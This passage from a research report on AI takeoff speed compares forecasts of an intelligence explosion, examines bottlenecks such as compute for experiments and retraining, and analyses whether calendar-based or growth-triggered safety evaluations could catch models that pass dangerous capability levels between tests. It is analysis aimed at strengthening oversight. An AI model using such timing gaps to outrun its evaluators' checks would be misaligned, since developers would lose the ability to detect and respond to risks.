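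Forethought also tested that conclusion with two variants. One allows for the time needed to train each new model, which barely changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year stays at about 60%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to about 30%, though this variant also uses more favourable values for r and the distance to the limits. Both variants share most of the original guesses, so the objection to those guesses still stands. A sceptic can challenge either the initial speed-up or r. Three years of progress in one year requires software to double 24 times. At the median speed-up, that takes nine months if r stays at 1, but more than five years if r is 0.6. If r is 0.6, it takes about 17 months even at the largest speed-up in Forethought's range.

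### The AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used a different method for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. They split the climb into milestones and estimated how long human researchers would take to get from one to the next without AI help or additional training compute. They then divided each estimate by how much AI would speed up the research.

The forecast starts with a superhuman coder, an AI system that does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times as fast and in far greater numbers. People still choose which experiments to run. The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, meets the same standard for the whole job. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be at that level. Otherwise, they expected people to need about four years to build the second from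 the first. The AI might need only new training exercises, or it might need a scientific advance such as learning from much less data.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates that a superhuman coder would make research 5 times as fast, and a superhuman AI researcher 25 times as fast. Getting from the first to the second would take four years of human work, which is about ten months at the first speed and two months at the second. Because research speeds up along the way, the forecast's simulation gave a median of about four months. The forecast estimates the later steps in the same way.

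| Milestone | Human-only time to the next | Research speed-up | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best human) | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000 | April 2028 |

The medians add up to about 118 years of human research done in 13 months. The speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 account for most of that compression, and they apply to systems that nobody has seen. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the last human-only step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is too little evidence to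 extrapolate conclusively. Forethought's model gives roughly a 20% chance of a climb faster than this median scenario.

### Revisions in both directions

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved later, to 2028, during work on the scenario, although 2027 remained his single most likely year. In December 2025 AI Futures, the group behind the scenario, replaced its model with one that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before that point.

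During 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier, back towards the original. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier and added two ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their engineers.

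The largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They now defined its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

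Their main new evidence was METR's investigation of Anthropic, published five days earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, even though Anthropic's researchers still used it mainly as an assistant.

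METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside measurement so far of AI speeding up AI research. But readers can't check much of it, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in that finding. METR also warned that the benchmarks may exaggerate the gain because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

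Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. After the METR report, most of the simple extrapolations by Lifland's group put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 speed-up, and a later date when the runs also had to match a much smaller speed-up in May.

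These revisions mostly concern when the climb begins, but they also imply one estimate of how long it lasts. If AI overtakes top experts at virtually everything before 2028, the climb from the AI-assisted research of November 2026 will have taken less than 14 months. Some readers who take the METR report seriously consider the new dates too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

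### Diminishing returns

One argument against a fast climb is that progress gets harder once the easy discoveries have been made. Chip design, agriculture and drug development all need far more researchers than they once did to keep progressing at the same rate. If AI software follows this pattern, even an enormous AI workforce might produce one burst of improvements and then slow down. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett as doubting that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

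*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) examines this objection and several others. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote the paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. The paper concludes that an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation, though it calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

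The estimates of diminishing returns come from Ho and Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. All three values are high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation, but the 90% intervals for two of them extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from having more chips. In a software explosion the number of chips would stay fixed, and r could be lower. The estimates could also be too low. For example, they mostly leave out improvements made after training, and a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not.

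Chan and colleagues also calculate what the central estimates would mean for speed. In their model the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ − β), where A is the quality of the software, λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. On average across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31. The next doubling then takes about 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current rate for training efficiency, nine doublings take

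4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This holds only if r stays at its estimated level and nothing else slows progress.

The calculation has no initial jump, so the climb starts much more slowly than in Forethought's model. Software doubles about 3.7 times in the first 12 months, compared with 2.7 times at today's pace. Most of the acceleration comes in the last few months. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at the extreme, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. The models have also worked so far only for growth of a few percent a year.

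### Experiments need chips

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million automated researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models. But these researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. If a team spends a week writing code and a week waiting for results, AI that writes the code instantly only halves the cycle. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this in the AI 2027 forecast, where coding becomes about 100 times as fast but research as a whole becomes only 5 times as fast.

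Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Forethought's formula lets more thinking make up for fewer experiments without any limit. If extra thinking is instead no use without enough experiments, the fixed supply of compute eventually caps the pace, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate which is closer to the truth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which they both co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

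The speed of the climb seems to depend on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues summarise the available data as showing that a software explosion is not possible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone would not solve this problem. They reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but they also make the frontier model bigger in effective compute, so an experiment at a given fraction of its size takes as much compute as before. However, researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this.

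Current practice suggests that experiments matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work that never directly became a product, and only 10% to final training runs. Yet the researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought that a tenth of the compute would slow them down by only 40%. Both can be true if many present experiments are of low value, but the researchers were guessing about a situation they had never been in. The need for compute to run experiments seems to be the strongest objection to a fast climb, and AI companies hold the data that could test it.

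### Tasks that resist automation

Even a few tasks that AI does badly could slow overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose total cost is the sum of two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each costs 50 units and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from 100 to 55. Further improvements to that process can never bring the total below 50. Progress looks explosive for a while and then stalls, which they call a growth spurt. Progress also stalls when a process reaches a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

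AI might also become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming superhuman at much else. An AI researcher can quickly test whether a change to its own code works, while biology and many other fields depend on slower and noisier real-world results. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in these narrow abilities could keep accelerating while progress in broader ones does not. In that case, the step from superhuman AI research to superintelligence could take much longer than the AI 2027 dates imply, though a narrow system could still be dangerous, for example in cyberattacks.

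The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work already shows this kind of resistance. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and most research is messier. He finds from internal data published by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend line suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than either predicted.

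Naam makes a good case against using a benchmark chart to predict when full automation will arrive. His case is weaker against the METR finding, because he used little or no data from Anthropic, and an assistant that can do only short tasks can still speed up the people it works for. It also has little bearing on speed after full automation. If he is right, the climb would start later, but Forethought's 60% would still apply.

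Chan and colleagues think, on theoretical grounds, that hard tasks need not prevent an explosion. They cite a model in which growth becomes explosive despite them, as long as automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much those tasks would slow the others.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these considerations into a single test. A 1% improvement in algorithms affects the rate of further improvements in two ways. It changes how hard the next ones are to find, an effect of x percent, and it makes AI more capable, by y percent. Each 1% gain in capability then raises the rate of improvements by z percent. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

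x + y × z > 1.

With invented values of 0.4 for x, 0.5 for y and 0.8 for z, the total is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful for research and z rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up. Full automation does not guarantee this acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues disagree on this point with I. J. Good, who thought an explosion would unquestionably follow. A bottleneck in compute, data or human judgement would lower z or y and could bring the total back below 1.

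They then apply the test to existing data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from what companies report about their engineers that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly four times that the test requires. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but that the gain per point has been rising and could reach the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues, who draw on the same work, agree.

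This estimate is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. The test is whether progress would keep accelerating if staff and chips stopped growing. Both are still growing, so AI can speed up progress without yet being able to sustain the acceleration on its own. The 9% is also a rough figure that predates the METR report and may already be out of date. The 15% threshold leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which higher revenue pays for more chips.

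The forecasts in the table that assume full automation don't include the probability that it will happen, so their figures need to be multiplied by that probability. For example, if full automation by a certain date has a 50% chance, Forethought's 60% becomes 30%.

| Forecast | Date | Start | End | Duration | Probability | Conditional on full automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder, assumed in March 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 4 months | Median; 80% interval 0 to 12 months | No, only on automated coding |
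| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder, assumed in March 2027 | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Median; 80% interval 3 months to over 70 years | No, only on automated coding |
| Forethought | August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | At least 3 years of progress | 1 year or less | About 60% | Yes |
| Forethought | August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | At least 3 years of progress | 4 months or less | About 40% | Yes |
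| Forethought | August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | At least 10 years of progress | 1 year or less | About 20% | Yes |
| Forethought | August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | At least 10 years of progress | 4 months or less | About 10% | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Software progress ten times as fast as today | About 1.5 years | None given; assumes r holds and no other bottleneck | Yes |
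| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2026 | AI-assisted research | Self-sustaining acceleration | None given | None given; not yet under way | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI-assisted research | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 14 months (during 2027) | Likely | No; assumes no deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI-assisted research | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Under 14 months (before 2028) | 35–65% | No; assumes no deliberate slowdown |
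| Zvi | After the November 2026 revision | AI-assisted research | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | No |

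## Are the gaps between model generations shrinking, and would they keep shrinking?

If AI were speeding up AI research as much as the faster forecasts assume, the time between clearly better models should shrink. Public releases come more often than they did in 2023, but many are small updates, and the gaps between full generations have not shrunk steadily since mid-2025. Measures that don't depend on the number of releases show that progress sped up in 2024, and Anthropic's unreleased models suggest it has sped up again. How far the gaps could shrink depends on how long a company takes to train a new model and how much it can improve an existing one.

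### Release dates

Each company chooses its own version numbers, so a common score is a better guide to generations. The table below uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year. A model counts as a new generation if it scores at least three points above the last one, which is about ten weeks of progress at that rate. The dates and scores come from Epoch AI and run to June 2026.

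| Model | Release date | Days since previous release | Score | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – | 143.1 | Starting point |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 144.3 | Update |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 | 149.6 | New generation |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.6 | New generation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 156.3 | Update |
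| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 158.3 | Update |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | 161.0 | New generation |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150.0 | Starting point |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.8 | Update |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.8 | New generation |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 155.9 | Update |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.2 | Update |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.6 | New generation |

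Anthropic's generations came 186, 73 and 124 days apart, and OpenAI's 126 and 133 days apart. Five gaps are too few to establish a trend, and the scores are imprecise. GPT-5's score of 150, for example, has a confidence interval from about 147 to 156. The three-point threshold is also arbitrary. With a five-point threshold, Anthropic's generations would be the same, but OpenAI would have only one new generation, GPT-5.3 Codex.

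Anthropic's releases got closer together in the spring of 2026, but some added little. Opus 4.7 gained less than a point in 70 days. The 12-day gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is also misleading, because Fable is a separate line that Anthropic places above Opus.

Frequent releases continued in the autumn. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and its *Announcements* page lists Fable 5.2 on 9 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November. The performance figures in TecAdmin's list are the companies' own, so they are weak evidence about which of these models were new generations.

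Some models never appear in a public list. According to The Indian Express, METR's investigation of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October. They finished a month or two apart, closer together than most of the generations in the table. But the dates don't show how much better each model was than the last, so these may not have been three generations.

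### Time at the top

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July how long each model had led the index before another passed it. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The three next-longest leads all began in 2024 and lasted 84 to 98 days. By June 2026, no later model had led for more than 61 days, and the median lead among the 17 leaders since GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

Competition can produce this apparent sharp acceleration even if no company is improving its models any faster. Suppose three companies each release a better model every six months. If they all release on the same day, the lead can change only twice a year. If they space their releases evenly, it can change every two months. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, so GPT-5 lost the lead to GPT-5 Pro by half a point. Epoch AI says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted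 only statistically significant increases.

Following each company separately avoids the effect of competition. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* to set the timing in a simulation of the AI market. Using the results of eight leading developers on 20 benchmarks, they measured how long each developer took to beat its own best score. The typical wait was between 2.5 and 3.3 months, depending on the kind of ability. The median was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic and 3.6 for Google. OpenAI's average was 4.4 months, much longer than its median, so some of its waits were very long.

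These figures measure how often a company makes a measurable advance, which may be much smaller than a generation. They also pool results from 2023 to 2026, so they can't show whether the time between advances is getting shorter.

### Faster progress or more releases?

The rate of improvement over time is better evidence on this question than the number of releases, because a company can split a six-point gain into three releases of two points each without making any extra progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

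Anthropic's public models improved at a similar rate after that. From Opus 4 to Fable 5, they gained 17.9 points in 383 days, or about 17 points a year. That is slightly faster than the trend of 15 points a year, but the rate did not double again.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has also been growing faster. METR (2026) estimated in January that it had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days counting only models from 2023 onwards, and every 89 days counting only those from 2024 onwards. If progress had been steady, all three figures would be about the same, however many models the companies had released.

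The size of the change is less certain. With its previous set of tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the choice of tasks matters. The new set has only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

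Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, accounting for failed attempts and for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

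The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so some of the apparent speed-up since 2024 may come from models moving through this easier range.

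A rough check is to use only models beyond that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. The horizon therefore doubled every 113 days, which is slower than every 89 days but much faster than every 196. This estimate depends on just two models, both with wide margins of error, but it suggests that the speed-up is not just a product of the scale.

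The evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving at tasks that a computer can mark, but lagged at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

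The case for a second speed-up since October 2025 depends heavily on unreleased models. They rule out a single jump with the arrival of Mythos and no change in the underlying rate, which Zvi notes could fit Anthropic's public models alone. Infobae reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anyone watching only public releases would have seen weaker evidence of acceleration, and seen it later.

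### What keeps the gap from reaching zero?

A company developing a new frontier model first runs smaller experiments to decide how to build it. It then does the main training run, followed by post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) put the main run at about three months when frontier releases were one to two years apart, so the run took up only about an eighth to a quarter of the gap between releases.

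This would change if AI made only the research faster. Suppose a generation takes 15 months, with 12 months of research followed by a three-month training run. If research becomes ten times as fast, the gap falls to just over four months, most of it taken up by the training run. Even if research took no time, the gap would be three months.

A company can release models more often by overlapping its training runs. If it starts a three-month run on the first of every month, it finishes a model every month, though each run gets only a share of the chips. But overlapping does not speed up the feedback loop in the same way. If an AI researcher finds a better training method on 15 March, the first run that can use it from the start begins on 1 April and ends on 1 July. The models finished in April, May and June all began training before the discovery.

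### Retraining from scratch

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider the time needed to train new models one of two main obstacles to an explosion. The other is the computing power that experiments require. AIs doing research might find improvements every day, but an improvement to the main training run doesn't make them smarter until the company trains a new model with it. If every run takes three months, the cycle of AIs building better AIs can't keep getting faster.

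Gains in training efficiency could shorten training runs, as is often argued, but each new model would then be a smaller improvement than a full-length run would produce. When a company doubles its training efficiency, it normally uses the gain to train a better model in the same time, though it could instead train an equally good model in half the time. If its runs normally take three months, a fourfold gain would give it four times the effective compute after three months, twice as much after six weeks, or the same amount after about three weeks.

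Forethought estimates that having to retrain models would make the acceleration in AI progress take about 20% longer but would not prevent it. Its best guess is that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the company would need a sixth doubling to halve the length of its training runs. In a more extreme case, where one doubling would be enough without retraining, the company would need two with it, so the acceleration would be half as fast.

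This assumes that a company can spread a shorter run across its chips efficiently. Training steps have to run one after another, so at some point adding chips stops saving time. Forethought accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if that point came early.

Forethought also built a simple simulation in which the delay matters more. It starts when a company has just trained an AI that can do all of the company's research, with software already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Without retraining, every improvement takes effect immediately. With retraining, half of the computing power goes to research and half to training the AI continuously. The simulation has no upper limit on software, so the time until capability becomes infinite stands in for the time to reach some real limit.

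| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or improvements outside the main training run are large. Its best guess of five doublings is also more cautious than any row in the table.

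The 20% and the threefold delay differ because they are based on different starting points. In the simulation, full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs still take months. In the simpler calculation, research speeds up gradually and the company shortens its runs along the way, so they are already short when automation is complete. Long runs would therefore slow a sudden explosion most, which is somewhat reassuring because a sudden explosion would give the least warning.

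This slows progress, but only to a limited extent. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and a company does not need to reach the end of the simulation to build something dangerous. In Forethought's later model, described in the last section, the target was three or ten years of progress rather than infinite progress, and the time needed for training barely changed the results.

### Progress without a new generation

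A company can improve a model without repeating the main training run. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025. Three months later, a new version trained to reason at length scored 144.9, although Epoch lists the same estimated training compute for both. At 15 points a year, the frontier would take more than four months to gain that much. The scores have wide, overlapping error margins, but post-training probably caused the gain, because another July version, tuned for ordinary replies, scored only 139.0.

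The software around a model, called its scaffold, can also matter. When METR moved to a new testing system, it ran several models on the same tasks in both systems. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in the old system and 78 in the new one, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR took this as reasonable evidence that both models were sensitive to their scaffolds. The difference almost vanished on METR's newer tasks, so the effect is hard to predict. But METR was not trying to improve the models' performance, and a developer that tried might gain more.

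Model names don't track these changes well. Epoch lists versions of GPT-4o from November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025, all under the name of a model that first appeared in May 2024. One model can also have two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards.

During a fast climb, improvements of this kind would probably come first. Forethought expects a company in a hurry to start with whatever takes effect soonest, such as fine-tuning. The column without retraining in the table above assumes that such improvements are enough by themselves. In that case, if three doublings are needed to double the pace, the climb would take 5 months instead of 16. Forethought did not model how far a company could get this way before it needed a new base model. If it could get far, its AI could improve by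 a generation or more between full training runs.

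## How much could happen between two evaluations?

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months. If progress is ten times as fast, effective compute grows about 59,000-fold in the same six months. At that rate, a company that tests its models twice a year could have models that pass a dangerous level of capability long before the next test.

The first section gave the condition for timely warning as T + E + R ≤ D − W, where D − W is the time between the first sign worth acting on and the dangerous level. That time depends on the size of the safety buffer, B, and on the speed of progress, v. The condition becomes

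T + E + R ≤ B / v.

As before, T is the interval between tests, E is the evaluation time and R is the response time. The worst case includes the whole interval because a model could cross the alarm level just after a test. If the crossing is equally likely to fall on any day, the average wait for the next test is half the interval.

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so it is easiest to express the buffer as months of progress at a baseline speed, and v as a multiple of that speed. With a baseline of ninefold growth a year, a buffer of factor b is worth

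B = 12 × ln b / ln 9 months.

At ninefold growth per year, a threefold buffer lasts six months, because two threefold increases make a ninefold increase. A sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months, or 4.9 months if progress is twice as fast.

### Six months at three speeds

The ninefold baseline comes from a footnote in Anthropic's current policy. In its example, training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold rather than 18-fold. The figures in the table are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they follow from numbers Anthropic uses to explain a definition.

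| | Baseline speed | Double speed | Ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute in a year | 9× | 81× | about 3.5 billion× |
| Growth in six months | 3× | 9× | about 59,000× |
| Growth in three months | 1.7× | 3× | 243× |
| Time to grow fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | 23 days |
| Time to cross a sixfold buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 30 days |
| Time left for testing and response, with a fourfold trigger and a sixfold buffer | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | about 7 days |

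Anthropic's policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when its speed doubles, provided that automated research is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to steepen. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times, which is close to that threshold, though METR measured benchmark scores rather than effective compute. Forethought gave about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year, or roughly ten times the speed, once AI does all AI research.

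At ten times the baseline speed, half a year would bring five years of baseline progress, a 59,000-fold increase. Forethought cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might yield a thousand times as many AI researchers, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. At the same speed, that increase would take about seven and a half months.

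### Calendar and growth triggers compared

With a sixfold buffer, testing every six months works reasonably well at the baseline speed of progress. Models use up a factor of three between tests, which leaves a factor of two, or 3.8 months, for testing and response. At double speed, a model can cross the whole buffer between two tests. Testing every three months still leaves 1.9 months at double speed, and a model can cross the whole buffer between tests only if progress is more than about 3.3 times the baseline speed.

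If a model is tested each time it grows fourfold, it cannot cross a sixfold buffer untested, however fast progress is. At worst, a factor of 1.5 remains when a test is triggered. In 2023, Anthropic chose a buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

A growth trigger shortens T but not E or R. Growth by a factor of 1.5 takes 2.2 months at the baseline speed and about a week at ten times that speed, but an expert study or a security upgrade takes just as long when models are improving faster.

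Anthropic's 2023 policy used both kinds of trigger, a fourfold increase and a three-month limit. At the baseline speed, the three-month limit comes well before the fourfold increase. The fourfold increase comes first only when progress is about 2.5 times as fast, and at that point 27 days remain for testing and response. The fourfold trigger therefore adds protection only for a company that can test and respond in less than 27 days.

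A smaller step between tests would help. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that more dangerous models might need testing after every doubling, which would leave a factor of three instead of 1.5. Developers would then have six months to test and respond at the baseline speed, three months at double speed and 18 days at ten times the speed. But at the highest speed, a test would be due every 11 or 12 days, so a company that needed a month for each round would have two or three rounds under way at once.

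A company whose schedule fails the timing condition may still catch the climb by luck. Suppose testing and response take two months together, the buffer is sixfold, and the company tests every six months. At double speed, the model crosses the buffer in 4.9 months, so a test has to start within the first 2.9 months, which happens about 48% of the time. At tenfold speed, the model crosses the buffer in 30 days, so no test can help because testing and response take two months.

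### When each generation comes sooner

The table above assumes a constant rate of progress. In an intelligence explosion, progress would accelerate, so a schedule that looked adequate at one test might be too infrequent by the next.

Suppose the first new model generation arrives after three months and each later gap is 0.7 times as long as the one before, giving gaps of 3, 2.1 and 1.47 months, and so on. These numbers are invented, but the gaps shrink only a little faster than the doubling times in the central estimate by Chan and colleagues, where each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last.

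Taken literally, the series has infinitely many generations in the first ten months. Training a model takes time, so the last column more realistically assumes that no gap is shorter than one month, which is about the shortest gap between the unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined.

| Generation | Month of arrival, no floor | Month of arrival, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
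| 2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 11.6 |

A company that tests every three months sees nothing alarming at first. It tests generation 1 at month 3 and generation 2 at month 6. Without a floor, four generations arrive between the tests at months 6 and 9, and the company tests only the last of them. If that test takes a month, the result comes at month 10, after the series has ended.

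With the floor, three generations arrive between months 6 and 9, and three more in every quarter after that. The test at month 9 covers generation 5, and by the time the result is ready a month later, the company has moved on to generation 6. The company's information is always somewhat out of date, but the lag doesn't grow.

Whether this is dangerous depends on how much each generation increases effective compute. If each one multiplies it by 1.5, four generations bring a 5.1-fold increase, which a sixfold buffer just covers. If each one doubles it, three generations already exceed the buffer with an eightfold increase, and four bring a 16-fold increase. The result also depends on how quickly the gaps between generations shrink. If each gap is 0.76 times as long as the last, with no minimum length, only two generations arrive between months 6 and 9, but seven arrive in the following quarter.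 A small error in the estimated rate can therefore move the fastest growth from one testing interval to the next.

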